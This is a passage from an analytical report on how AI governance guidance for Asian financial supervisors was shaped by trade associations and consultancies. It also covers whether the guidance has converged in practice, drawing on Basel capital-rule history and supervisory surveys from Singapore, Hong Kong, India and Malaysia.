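The outline of the long handbook came from MAS. Its four sections match those of the November 2025 draft guidelines, and MAS plans to update it to reflect supervisory expectations, according to the announcement on Mondo Visione. But the industry could also have influenced MAS, which had worked with the consortium for more than two years before publishing the draft and had reviewed banks' practices in 2024. If one bank already rated its models by impact, complexity and reliance, MAS could have adopted the idea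 and passed it on to all the other banks through the guidelines and the handbook.

Firms may have even more influence on the guidance for AI agents. In July 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reported that MAS and the industry were working on safeguards under the BuildFin.ai programme. MAS will not consult on further guidance for agents until 2027, so some firms will have spent months helping to design the safeguards before others are asked about them.

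Banks also write guidance without MAS. The Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI four days after the toolkit came out, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published*. Private groups also co-write guidance outside Singapore. In Indonesia, OJK wrote its fintech code with four trade associations.

### One association's letter to MAS

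The letter that ASIFMA (2026) sent to MAS on 30 January is the clearest record of what international firms wanted from Singapore. It contains about 75 comments over 13 pages. ASIFMA has about 150 members, including banks, asset managers and law firms. The table compares the letter's main requests with those in the association's October 2025 letter to Bank Negara Malaysia.

| Request to MAS | Reason given | Also in the letter to Malaysia? |
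|---|---|---|
| Use the OECD's definition of an AI system | Clear terms are needed for effective supervision | Yes, with the definition quoted |
| Do not require a new committee for AI risk | Existing risk committees can oversee AI | No |
| Accept global or regional inventories, with full details only for riskier uses | Parent companies already keep central lists | No |
| Do not use complexity as a main test of risk | Simple models can do more harm than complex ones | No, but it asked for lighter rules for low-risk uses |
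| Limit third-party controls to AI that a firm buys | Most suppliers will use AI somewhere in their work | Partly: it wanted suppliers to share accountability |
| Consider a longer or phased start | The guidelines are broad and firms face other countries' rules too | No |

The gaps in the last column mean little, because Bank Negara had asked general questions and had not proposed committees or a start date.

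MAS partly met the association's request for more time. Its members had not objected to 12 months if MAS offered checklists and templates, but they suggested longer for inventories, life-cycle controls and suppliers. MAS gave extra time for life-cycle controls, according to Digital Policy Alert, but not for inventories, which are part of a firm's risk management systems. The MindForge toolkit provided some of the practical help the members wanted, but it came out only seven weeks after the letter, so the consortium must already have been working on it.

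MAS seems to have refused the association's request on third parties. The association wanted the controls to apply mainly to products like the loan-scoring model, and to leave out AI that suppliers use internally. For example, the company that carries a bank's cash might plan its routes with AI that the bank did not buy and may not know about. CNA reports that firms remain accountable for third-party AI used in delivered services. MAS may still have reduced what a bank must do about a supplier's internal tools.

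The four key expectations that MAS announced, as reported by Xinhua, are too general to show whether MAS acted on the requests about definitions, committees, inventories and complexity. The association supported one of the four expectations, proportionality, but MAS had already included it in the draft.

Even if a change matched a request exactly, that would be weak evidence that the request caused it. If MAS would have revised a tenth of the points in the letter anyway, the association could count seven or eight successes without having had any influence. Other firms had also asked for changes, and MAS had its own reasons to give small lenders more time.

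#### Disagreement within the industry

Financial firms did not all want the same thing. Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says* compares the association's response with two others. The Investment Company Institute (2026), an American association of fund managers, wrote to MAS on the same day. It called the proposals relatively prescriptive and thought existing rules were adequate for AI. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for electronic trading, favoured committees drawn from different parts of a firm. It also wanted to keep complexity as a test of risk and to add tests for how far a failure could spread and how sharply a system reacts to small changes.

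Both sides of the argument about complexity have merit. ASIFMA pointed out that a simple model can affect many clients while a complicated internal tool affects none. It added that if every AI agent counts as complex, the label cannot separate risky agents from harmless ones. But when two models would do equal harm if they failed, the more complex one is usually harder to test, so examiners have reason to look at it more closely. MAS could have found industry support for either keeping or dropping the complexity test.

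#### A trace of EY

Two links in the letter, to Veritas and the EU's AI Act, run through an email security service and contain the address of a mailbox at EY Singapore, part of the international accounting and consulting firm. Someone at EY therefore probably received or handled at least that passage. EY may have drafted it, collected comments from members or forwarded an email. EY's role is worth investigating because the published letter carries only the association's name, and a consultancy that works for several associations or supervisors could spread the same wording without ever being named as an author.

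### The same arguments in Malaysia and India

In its letter to Bank Negara, ASIFMA warned that a definition of AI unique to Malaysian finance would raise costs and make cross-border work harder. It quoted the OECD's definition but left out the sentence on how systems differ in autonomy and in how they adapt after deployment. If Bank Negara later adopts the OECD's wording with the same omission, the letter would be one possible source, though many people quote only the first sentence.

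The association also recommended that Malaysia study the approaches of Singapore and Hong Kong, which it said focused on customer-facing AI. It cited the FEAT principles and the HKMA's 2024 circular on generative AI, which both fit that description. But the HKMA's 2019 principles cover banks' use of AI in general, and MAS published a paper on AI model risk in 2024. Less than four weeks after the letter, MAS issued draft guidelines that also covered many internal tools. The association then told MAS that the guidelines' scope was too broad and recommended an approach like that of Hong Kong and other regulators in the region.

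Trade associations can thus make supervisors' texts more alike, but they are selective about which provisions they pass on. In these letters, the association pointed each authority to the less demanding parts of its neighbours' guidance. A supervisor that relied on such letters to learn about the region would think regulation there was lighter than it is.

In its Malaysian letter, the association cited India as an example to avoid. It had objected when SEBI, India's securities regulator, proposed in June 2025 to make firms solely accountable for third-party AI, to require full explanations of a model's logic and to have bias removed from datasets. The association thought firms could explain a bought model's results afterwards and monitor bias, but could not inspect the workings of a supplier's model or remove bias from data they never saw. Business Standard reported that it had made a similar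 case for shared responsibility in response to a SEBI paper of November 2024. The argument about third parties reached supervisors in India, Malaysia and Singapore within about 14 months.

### One template for many countries

Suppose a bank uses the same loan model in eight countries, and preparing a file on it for one supervisor takes 30 hours. Eight separate files would take 240 hours. A single file that satisfies the strictest supervisor might take 50 hours, plus five for each country's local details, or 90 in all. The bank would save 150 hours, and the other seven supervisors would receive a file based on the strictest supervisor's requirements.

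Later, one of the seven supervisors consults on its own guidance. The bank can truthfully report that it already keeps an inventory of its models and rates them, and the supervisor can ask all banks to do the same without much resistance from the largest ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar process, the "Brussels effect", for European Union law. Companies apply EU rules worldwide because making separate products costs more, and they then have a reason to want the same rules for their competitors at home.

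In its letter to MAS, ASIFMA wrote that many parent companies develop AI and its controls centrally and keep a single global inventory. It asked MAS to accept global or regional committees as meeting its expectations, and to let the senior officer responsible for AI risk be based outside Singapore.

However, a group with headquarters in London or New York may have built such a policy around British or American guidance on model risk, rather than the rules of the strictest Asian supervisor. Similar files in Singapore and Bangkok could then both derive from SR 11-7, the American guidance. A common template would also not fit some local rules, such as South Korea's principle that AI should only assist people.

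Vendors sell templates to firms that lack a group policy. Six weeks after MAS issued its final guidelines, the Singapore company iCOMPASS launched a product that combines an AI inventory, risk assessment, approvals, testing and oversight, according to Thailand Business News' *Singapore’s iCOMPASS Launches KY-AI to Help Financial Institutions Govern Autonomous AI* (2026). This was a press release, so it isn't evidence of how well the product works or how many banks bought it. A Thai lender that used the product would organise its records much as MAS expects, even if the Bank of Thailand had not asked it to.

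Advisers can make voluntary guidance firmer than intended. Linklaters tells financial institutions to assess themselves against all 17 considerations in the executive handbook and then adopt the recommended practices in proportion to their risks. KPMG presented the Indian committee's recommendations as a framework the Reserve Bank had released. A compliance officer who reads only the adviser's summary may treat a suggestion as a requirement.

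Technology companies also pay for research on regulation. AWS commissioned a 2025 report on AI in Asia-Pacific finance from the consultancy Flint Global. AWS rents computing power to banks and was a member of MindForge, so it had a commercial interest in how supervisors treat outside suppliers. The report is evidence that AWS wanted to take part in the regional debate, but its existence does not show that it influenced any supervisor.

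### Do consultants cause the spread?

Research on policy transfer gives some reason to think that consultants help spread governance principles among regulators. Dolowitz and Marsh include consultants among the main agents of transfer and warn that they tend to recommend "best practice" from elsewhere with little attention to local conditions. DiMaggio and Powell noted in 1983 that large organisations choose from a small number of major consulting firms, which spread a few organisational models widely. Accenture and EY are such firms.

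Diane Stone separates the "hard" transfer of laws and policy instruments from the "soft" transfer of ideas and norms. She argues that think tanks, consultancies and other non-state agents matter more in soft transfer, because officials must formally decide to adopt a law or an instrument. MindForge lies somewhere between the two, since its members wrote a detailed practical tool but did so at the invitation of the supervisor whose guidelines the tool supports.

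The opposing view is that consultants only follow demand. MAS published FEAT before it set up Veritas, and iCOMPASS launched its product after the final guidelines. Bank Negara's discussion paper asked firms what they had encountered in other jurisdictions and which lessons might suit Malaysia, so the trade association was answering that question when it recommended Singapore and Hong Kong.

The association is also unlikely to be the cause of new guidance, because it told Bank Negara that the existing technology-neutral rules were broadly sufficient and asked it to review them thoroughly before considering anything more. The association might still influence how any new guidelines define AI or divide responsibility between a bank and its suppliers.

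Consultants and trade associations are more likely to have influenced the contents of Asia's AI guidance than the decisions to issue it. An authority that has already decided to issue guidance may ask a consultancy for a draft, and the consultancy may adapt one it wrote for a neighbouring authority. Under the definitions used for policy diffusion, this is transfer without diffusion. The evidence that private firms influenced the contents is strongest in Singapore, where they helped to write an official handbook. Elsewhere, most of the evidence shows only that firms offered advice, which supervisors may have ignored.

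Successive drafts of the MindForge handbook, marked to show who wrote each passage, would reveal whether Accenture and the banks supplied ideas that MAS then put in its guidelines. A draft from before November 2025 with the three-factor risk rating would be especially useful, as would MAS's working papers from the same months. Researchers would also need all the consultation responses and MAS's reasons for each change, to see which requests came from one association and which from nearly everyone.

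Contracts between supervisors and consultancies would show who hired whom, when, and whether the supervisor had already chosen its approach. If an unusual phrase appeared in a consultancy's slides for one central bank and later in another client's guidelines, but in no earlier public text, the consultancy probably passed it on. Bank groups' internal AI policies from before and after 2018 would show which supervisor's expectations the banks were trying to meet.

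## What convergence means, and what earlier financial standards showed

A bank that uses one template in eight countries will send similar files to eight supervisors. One examiner may rerun the bank's tests, while another may only check that the file has arrived. Anyone who says that AI supervision in Asia has converged therefore has to specify what has become more alike and since when.

### Ways to measure convergence

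*Cross-national policy convergence* (Knill, 2005) defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy, such as its aims or instruments, across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. Two documents that are alike today may have been just as alike ten years ago, in which case they have not converged over that period.

Researchers most often look for a fall in variation among countries (sigma-convergence). They can also ask whether laggards are catching up with leaders (beta-convergence) or whether countries are moving towards a model, such as an international standard (delta-convergence). Knill warns that evidence of one kind of convergence does not imply another.

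Suppose the guidance of four supervisors covers 2, 4, 6 and 8 of ten common controls, and five years later it covers 6, 7, 8 and 9. The standard deviation halves, from 2.2 to 1.1, and the text that covered the fewest controls gains the most, so this is both sigma- and beta-convergence. Now suppose two supervisors' texts cover 2 and 5 controls, and the first rises to 10 while the second rises to 6. The first has overtaken the second, but the gap between them has grown from 3 to 4, so this is beta-convergence without sigma-convergence.

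Movement towards a model can also mislead, because two texts can both move closer to it while becoming less alike. Suppose two supervisors' texts contain the same three items from a ten-item international standard, and each supervisor then adds three items that the other does not. Both texts are now closer to the standard, but they differ on six items where they used to be identical. The OECD compared national definitions of AI with its own at a single date, so its results show how close countries are to its model but not whether they are converging on it.

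Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, add direction and scope. Direction is whether the average moves towards stricter or laxer rules, and scope is how many countries and policies are converging. A few countries can converge on policies very different from everyone else's. Holzinger and Knill study the policies governments adopt, not the effects of those policies, and warn that adoption is "a poor predictor" of implementation.

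### Wording, instruments, practice and behaviour

At least four things can converge in AI guidance: wording, legal instruments, supervisory practice and firm behaviour. Wording is the easiest to study because the documents are public. Legal instruments can differ even when the wording matches, since the same sentence may appear in a discussion paper in one country and a binding rule in another. Supervisory practice covers what examiners ask for and how they respond to inadequate answers. Firm behaviour is what banks do with their models, whether or not examiners are checking.

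Suppose supervisors A and B both publish AI guidelines, and a researcher compares them on ten items. The guidelines agree on nine, which both supervisors require, but only A requires the tenth, a plan for switching a model off.

The examiners agree on only four of the ten items. Both check that a bank has an inventory and a board-approved AI policy, and neither looks at fairness tests or the explanations that customers receive. Only A's examiners check the other six. A bank that has only an inventory and a board-approved policy would pass in B's jurisdiction and fail on six points in A's.

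A study of the texts would find 90% agreement, more than twice the figure for examinations. It could also get the trend wrong. Suppose that some years earlier the texts had agreed on 5 items and the examiners on 6, including four that neither team checked. A then hired specialists who began to check two of those four. Agreement between the texts rose from 5 items to 9, while agreement between the examiners fell from 6 to 4. Practice diverged because A improved, so divergence is not always bad. The two teams would have agreed on all ten items if A's examiners had stopped checking everything that B's ignored.

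A study of texts can also miss similarities in practice, since two authorities may publish very different documents while their examiners work from the same old checklist for model risk.

### Decoupling and mock compliance

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation's formal policy and daily work can differ for years. Organisations adopt some structures because outsiders expect them. If those structures get in the way of the work, managers keep the two separate, which is called decoupling, and avoid close inspection of either. For example, a bank might set up an AI ethics committee and mention it in the annual report, while the credit department never sends it a model to review.

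Mock compliance is a similar gap between an international standard and what a country or its firms do. The political scientist Andrew Walter studied it in *Governing finance* (Walter, 2008). An earlier paper, *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards* (Walter, 2004), sets out four points at which compliance can fail. A legislature may reject the standard. A government may pass it and then choose not to enforce it, known as regulatory forbearance. The agency in charge may lack the skills or money to enforce it, or its officials may take bribes. Finally, private firms may evade it.

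Outsiders struggle to tell these failures apart, because a government that has promised the IMF a reform would rather blame its civil service than admit it never meant to enforce the rule. AI guidance mostly avoids the first kind of failure, since supervisors can issue it without a vote in the legislature. This makes guidance easier to adopt, but it also makes adoption weaker evidence that anyone intends to act on it.

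### East Asia after the crisis of 1997

The large Western economies blamed the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 on poor financial governance in the region. The G7 asked specialist bodies to write standards and gave the IMF and the World Bank the job of spreading them. Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand all came under intense pressure to comply. Walter examined banking supervision in all but Thailand, corporate governance in all but Indonesia, and financial disclosure in South Korea, and found varying degrees of mock compliance. The depth of the crisis and the family ownership of many firms made real compliance expensive for companies and politically difficult for governments.

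The 2004 paper predicts that such gaps will be largest where compliance costs firms a lot and is hard for outsiders to check. An IMF standard for publishing economic data cost little to meet, and anyone could check on a website whether a country met it. By the end of 2003, 8 of the 10 major East Asian economies met it. International accounting standards were costly for companies and hard to monitor, and none of the 10 had fully adopted them. However, this comparison shows only that costly standards spread more slowly, because mock compliance requires formal adoption first. Walter found that the pressure to adopt the accounting standards was fairly weak.

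Rules on bank capital are a better test, because nearly every country adopted them. Under the Basel Committee's 1988 accord, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. In a World Bank survey, 90% of countries reported using this minimum. Walter compared banks' official capital ratios with ratings of their financial strength by the credit rating agency Moody's, which run from A (strongest) to E:

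| Economy | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D− |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D− |
| Japan | 10.5% | D− |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| United States | 12.4% | B |

By their reported figures, Indonesian banks were much better capitalised than American ones, yet they had the lowest Moody's rating in the table. This mismatch alone does not prove that they broke the rules, because Moody's was judging overall strength, and a bank can follow every rule and still be weak in a weak economy.

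The way banks counted bad loans is more direct evidence. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and capital of 10, which gives a capital ratio of 10%. If it reports that it will lose 8 on bad loans, its capital falls to 2 and its ratio to about 2%. A supervisor who lets the bank postpone reporting that loss can make the 8% minimum meaningless without changing the rule.

Thailand's rules allowed much of this. From April 2000, banks could immediately count some restructured loans as healthy, although many later went bad again. The Singaporean bank DBS owned a Thai subsidiary, Thai Danu Bank, and MAS required DBS to explain in its accounts the difference between the two countries' rules. Under Singapore's classification, the subsidiary's bad loans would have been about five times as high, making a bank that was solvent by Thai standards insolvent. This is only one bank, but the comparison is unusually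 clean because both sets of rules were applied to the same loans.

Singapore and Hong Kong came much closer to real compliance, as did South Korea to a lesser extent. Singapore and Hong Kong set their minimum capital ratio at 12% instead of 8%, which Walter interprets as a signal to investors. Their banks had come through the crisis in better shape, so they could afford to comply. National wealth does not explain the difference, since Japan was also rich, yet expected tax savings made up more than half of its major banks' core capital. Regulatory independence does not explain it either, since Singapore had no independent regulator.

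### Why developing countries adopt Basel rules

Later versions of the Basel rules are far more complex and were written with large international banks in mind. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) used a survey of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee to measure how far these versions had spread. By 2015, 71 had adopted some part of Basel II, the version agreed in 2004. But the average jurisdiction had adopted only 3.5 of its 10 parts, and 1.3 of the 8 parts of Basel III, which followed the global financial crisis. Counting adopters would therefore greatly overstate how similar the rules were, and the same may be true of counting Asian supervisors with AI guidance.

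The survey relied on what regulators reported, and Jones and Zeitz drew no conclusions about compliance. A later book, *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020), drew on case studies of 11 countries and regions and on more than 200 interviews. It found that regulators rarely adopted the rules mainly to reduce financial risk. Some politicians wanted to attract foreign capital or build a financial centre. Large domestic banks that hoped to expand abroad wanted foreign regulators to trust them. Officials also followed peers they met in international networks, and some acted on advice from the IMF or the World Bank.

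That advice was often cautious. The IMF, the World Bank and the FSB told countries with limited supervisory capacity to get the basics right first, but many moved faster anyway. The two studies' findings on foreign banks differ. In the 2017 statistics, adoption was associated with an internationalised banking sector, but the case studies found that local branches of foreign banks adapted to the host country and seldom pressed for global rules. International banks may therefore not always push Asian supervisors towards common AI guidance.

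Pakistan had adopted 14 of the 18 components of Basel II and III by January 2019, the most of any case in the book. The IMF and World Bank had promoted Basel I there, politicians and then regulators promoted Basel II, and banks that had expanded abroad promoted Basel III. Vietnam had adopted only three components, and for years it did not enforce even its simpler rules.

Vietnam's central bank introduced rules like those of the first Basel accord in 1999. It misread the definition of capital and made the requirement stricter than the original. Banks had three years to comply but could not meet the minimum. In 2006 the government formally committed itself to Basel standards, but a banking crisis soon followed. In June 2011 the official share of bad loans was 3.2%, while the rating agency Fitch put it at about 13%. Some weak banks that later had to be rescued or restructured reported higher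 capital ratios than the strongest banks in the country. The central bank also changed its rules to let banks reclassify their debts.

A regulator can depart from a standard without engaging in mock compliance. The Philippine central bank openly adjusted the Basel capital requirements for loans to small and medium-sized firms so that the rules would not discourage banks from lending to them. Its practice matched its written rules, though both differed from the international model.

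### When adopted rules changed behaviour

Cost to firms had the most influence on compliance in these cases. Banks changed their behaviour where they could afford to follow the rules, and governments tolerated breaches where enforcement would have closed banks or cut off credit. AI controls cost money but rarely threaten a bank's survival, so supervisors have less reason to tolerate breaches than they had with capital rules in 1998.

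A government also gains little by paying for enforcement if outsiders reward it for written rules alone. According to Jones, investors and foreign regulators often judge the quality of a country's supervision by whether it has adopted the latest standard, and are unlikely to notice whether it has adopted all of the standard or only part.

Examiners need the skill to check what banks tell them. Jones cites an estimate that a competent clerk could work out a bank's required capital under the first Basel accord on the back of a small envelope, while a large bank under Basel II could need more than 200 million calculations. The more complex the method, the more easily a bank can manipulate the result without an examiner noticing. Supervisory capacity can also be a political choice. In the Philippines, a widely respected central bank once had a weak bank supervision department, and one study attributed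 this weakness to the interests of powerful oligarchs.

If the same logic holds for AI, some parts of the guidance will change banks' behaviour more than others. The last column of this table is only a prediction.

| What the bank should do | Cost to the bank | Can others check it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that it uses AI | Low | Yes, from its website and forms | Real compliance |
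| Keep an inventory of AI uses | Moderate | Examiners can read the list but may not spot what is missing | A real list with gaps |
| Test a loan model for unfair treatment and correct it | High | Only with the bank's data and specialist skills | Test reports, but few corrections |
| Have an officer review each decision | High | Examiners can see a signature but not how much thought went into it | Approvals with little review |

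Mock compliance also needs outside pressure. Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand were under strong pressure when they borrowed from the IMF, but no such loans are tied to AI guidance. A supervisor that finds the guidance too burdensome can publish a discussion paper instead, or publish nothing. Banks have less choice once their supervisor has issued guidelines, so for AI, a gap between policy and practice is more likely within banks than between supervisors and international bodies.

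### External assessment

The Basel Committee checks whether its members have adopted its standards. Its reviews compare each member's domestic regulations with the agreed minimum and cover 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The Committee publishes a report and a grade for each jurisdiction. In December 2025 it graded Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", one notch below the top grade, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes assessment reports on the implementation of its global standards* (2025). Reviews of the leverage ratio, which limits how much banks can borrow, are now under way. The Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* lists Japan and South Korea for the last quarter of 2026 and China and Indonesia for the second quarter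 of 2027.

Adoption is slow even with these reviews. The Basel Committee (2026) reported that only three quarters of members had published all the rules for the final Basel III standards by the end of September 2026, although the standards were due to take effect in January 2023. The country reviews mostly concern regulations. A grade of "compliant" means that a country's text matches the standard, so a researcher who used the grades to measure supervision would repeat the mistake in the example of A and B.

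The IMF and the World Bank look more closely at practice. Their joint Financial Sector Assessment Program covers the Basel Committee's core principles for supervision, which include how supervisors inspect banks and deal with weak ones. In its early years the programme was voluntary, and countries could decide whether to publish the results. By February 2004, more than six years after the crisis began, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published none, according to Walter. Hong Kong had published nine assessments of individual standards and South Korea eight. The five countries that had published none have all taken part since. In 2010 the IMF made its part of the review mandatory for the most important financial centres.

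Assessors have their own reasons to be lenient. If the IMF had announced in 2004 that Thai or Indonesian banks were short of capital, depositors might have rushed to withdraw their money, and the governments would have had to fund a rescue. Published reports could also leave out sensitive information, and private analysts complained that the reports were outdated and too dense to use.

AI guidance does not appear to have an equivalent, since the FSB's sound practices and IOSCO's toolkit do not grade countries. GFMA's *AI Newsletter June 2026* (2026) reports that the Basel Committee said in June it would keep monitoring AI and exchanging views among supervisors. A graded review would also need an agreed minimum to grade against, and the FSB describes its 12 practices as a voluntary menu. The IMF could more easily ask about AI when it assesses how a country supervises banks' risk management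 in general, because a standard for that already exists.

### Formal adoption as a first step

Some reformers accept mock compliance as an early stage. Walter concedes that convergence may take time, and that a demanding standard can weaken the domestic groups that oppose reform. Officials who want stricter supervision can point to a published commitment when they ask for staff or challenge a powerful bank.

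Vietnam's experience gives this argument some support. In 2009, while its central bank was still tolerating false figures, the country set up an agency to inspect and supervise banks. In 2014 the central bank chose ten banks to try out Basel II. They missed the 2015 deadline, but at the end of 2016 the central bank issued new capital rules for all commercial banks, to take effect in 2020. The Vietnam chapter in Jones describes this later effort as more genuine. But the economy had also recovered by then, so banks could better afford to comply. Vietnam might have tightened its supervision then even without the promises of 1999 and 2006.

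Rules can also do harm when policymakers rely on them before they work. After 1997 the IMF pressed Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand to free their financial markets further while adopting stricter standards. Where the standards existed only on paper, banks gained new freedoms without the supervision meant to make those freedoms safe. A supervisor could make a similar mistake with AI by letting banks hand more decisions to AI agents because its guidelines require human oversight, before its examiners have checked that the oversight happens.

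## Whether AI guidance has made practice more alike

Two supervisors could publish identical AI guidelines without changing what any bank does. Shared wording makes practice more alike only if supervisors use it to ask for the same thing, they check whether firms do it, and firms change because of the guidance. A firm might follow guidance that nobody checks, but experience with bank capital rules gives little reason to expect this.

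Most of the texts say that boards should oversee AI and that firms should test their models, explain the results and keep some human control. Otherwise they differ. Japan's supervisor sets no expectations, South Korea's wants AI only to assist people, and Hong Kong's wording on fairness is stricter than Singapore's. Some of the most detailed demands do not apply yet. Singapore's controls over the life cycle of AI systems, for example, start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. Any effect the guidance has had so far is most likely to be in a few basic controls.

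### What supervisors can see

The OECD found in 2025 that most Asian authorities lack complete information on how financial firms use AI. India, Japan and Malaysia have surveyed firms to learn more. An examiner who does not know which banks use AI to score loans cannot choose which of them to visit. AI inventories should help, because a supervisor can ask each bank for its list.

Even with the list, examiners need to know what to look for. The OECD's *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* concludes that member countries have appropriate rules for AI in finance, but that supervisors may find them hard to interpret and implement. In Asia, that conclusion covers only Japan and South Korea. The evidence on poorer countries is also thin. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank survey of 27 authorities in emerging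 and developing economies, found that most had limited ability to monitor AI in firms or judge its effects. But 17 of the 27 were African, so at most ten were Asian.

The largest recent survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other authorities worldwide. Among the firms, 40% had reached an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 20% of the authorities. Nearly half of the authorities were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it at all. When asked what held them back, 48% named a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent and 45% their technology.

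These figures describe how authorities use AI themselves, which is an imperfect guide to how well they examine banks. An examiner can ask who approved a loan model and read the testers' report without using any AI. But an examiner who has never built or tested a model will struggle to notice that the testers checked the wrong thing.

Supervisors are catching up in their own use of AI. In Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), about 74% of 35 institutions used AI for supervision, up from 24% a year earlier, though the institutions may not be the same ones as the year before. The figure is much higher than Cambridge's 20% partly because it counts any use. The most common use was summarising documents, which lets an examiner get through more of a bank's policies but does not test the bank's model. It could make supervision depend more on what banks write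 about their models than on how the models behave.

### Examinations in Hong Kong

The HKMA carried out 138 on-site examinations in 2025, including one on model risk management, according to its published figures. It had carried out none on that subject in 2024. It also carried out 1,069 thematic reviews, each on a single topic, and nine of these were on model risk, up from seven. The HKMA supervises 176 institutions. At ten model risk examinations and reviews a year, it would need more than 17 years to reach them all, even if it never returned to the same one.

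The count probably understates the attention the HKMA pays to AI. Examiners could also ask about AI in the 28 examinations and 98 reviews on operational and technology risk, or in the 229 reviews on consumer protection. But many of the models that banks use contain no AI, so some of the ten may not have involved it. The HKMA does not report separately how often its staff checked a bank against its AI principles.

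The HKMA followed banks more closely on their use of AI to spot suspicious payments. Banks with significant operations in Hong Kong submitted plans indicating that more than 30% of them already used AI to monitor transactions and that more than 80% would within two years. The HKMA also said that the good practices it had shared had led to a 95% increase in banks' ability to detect deepfakes in real time. It did not explain how it measured this, and the spread of deepfakes gave banks their own reason to improve. Still, both cases suggest that a supervisor can change what banks do with AI when it picks one concrete task and follows up. But in both cases the HKMA was encouraging banks to use technology against crime, which many of them wanted to do anyway. It would be harder to persuade a bank to delay a profitable loan model until it has been tested for bias.

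Penalties are weak evidence of whether supervisors enforce AI guidance. In 2025 the HKMA recorded 57 breaches of banking law outside the rules on capital and liquidity, mostly of reporting duties. Ignoring the AI principles would not count as a breach, because they are not law. A supervisor that found a harmful loan model would probably write to the bank privately, and any fine would have to cite a binding rule, such as one on consumer protection. Published examination findings would be better evidence.

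### Singapore's review of 2024

MAS has come closest to publishing such findings. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of AI models, and it published the results in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Most of the banks kept a formal inventory of their AI. A small number still used spreadsheets for this, which MAS considered more prone to errors such as outdated records. One bank linked its inventory of AI uses to its records on data, technology and operations, so that staff could see which controls applied to each model.

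All the banks had added a section on explainability to their standards for developing models. Some set a minimum level of explainability for each kind of use, with the strictest for credit decisions, while others let the model's owner choose a level and justify it. Validation also differed. One bank had independent staff check every AI system before launch. Most of the others required this only for riskier systems and let another team of developers review the rest. A loan model would probably get an independent check at any of these banks, but a model used to pick customers for a marketing campaign might not.

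For uses that could seriously affect individuals, most of the banks assessed whether the AI systematically disadvantaged particular groups. They listed protected attributes such as sex, race and age, checked whether a model used them, and where necessary measured the effect on the groups at risk. A bank could keep a protected attribute in a model if it justified doing so, for example by comparing the model's accuracy with and without it.

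MAS was looking for good practices to share, so its paper reports what banks did well and describes almost no failures. The paper does not state how many banks MAS reviewed, and it uses words such as "most" and "some" instead of figures. It also notes that the quality of AI risk management may vary significantly among financial institutions. The review is good evidence that some banks in Singapore had strong controls, but it cannot show how common those controls were across the industry.

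### Surveys in India and Malaysia

India has much better data. Between February and May 2025, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) surveyed 612 of the firms it supervises, which together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 (21%) were using or developing AI. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks were, compared with 27% of the 171 non-bank finance companies. Over roughly the same months, the Reserve Bank surveyed a further 76 banks, finance companies and technology firms in more depth, then interviewed technology or data officers at 55 of them.

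Among the 127 firms with AI, controls were patchy. Only 15% used tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's result, and 18% kept audit logs, which the HKMA had asked Hong Kong's banks for in 2019. Bias checks were more common, at 35%, but firms made them only during development. The Reserve Bank surveyed the firms before its committee made any recommendations, so these figures are a baseline for India and not a result of its guidance.

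Bank Negara Malaysia's survey of 120 respondents was mainly about adoption. Rowena (2025), in *6 Out of 10 Financial Firms Are Betting on AI*, reports that more than a third of firms had an institution-wide AI strategy and over a quarter had a dedicated AI centre. Most applications supported human decisions instead of replacing them. One in five firms said their senior leaders actively used generative AI in their own work.

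The table compares the three sets of results. A dash means the account of that country's results gives no comparable finding.

| Practice | Singapore: selected banks, 2024 | India: firms using or developing AI, 2025 | Malaysia: 120 responses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Banks mostly had one | – | – |
| Policy at the top | Most had central statements on responsible use | About a third of respondents had some board-level framework | More than a third had an institution-wide AI strategy |
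| Independent checks | One bank for all AI, most others for riskier AI | 14% carried out regular audits | – |
| Bias checks | Most, for uses with a serious effect on individuals | 35%, during development only | – |
| Explainability | All had it in their standards | 15% used tools such as SHAP or LIME | – |
| Human review | Banks required it when generative AI aided decisions | 28% relied on it | Most applications supported human decisions |
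| Monitoring after launch | All monitored their AI | 21% watched for changes in data or model behaviour | – |

Much of the large apparent gap between Singapore and India comes from how the two authorities collected their evidence. MAS chose a group of banks and asked about their standards, while the Reserve Bank surveyed firms of many sizes and asked what they did. A bank can include explainability in its standards without using SHAP. Most of the Indian firms also used simple rule-based or moderately complex models, and a refusal under a simple rule, such as rejecting every applicant with two missed payments, can be explained without special software.

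No row has usable figures for all three countries. The row on top-level policy comes closest, but an AI strategy may be a plan to sell more loans, which is very different from a board's framework for controlling risk. None of the three authorities repeated its questions on controls in a later year, so these results can show differences between countries but not whether those differences are shrinking.

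### Guidance that followed practice

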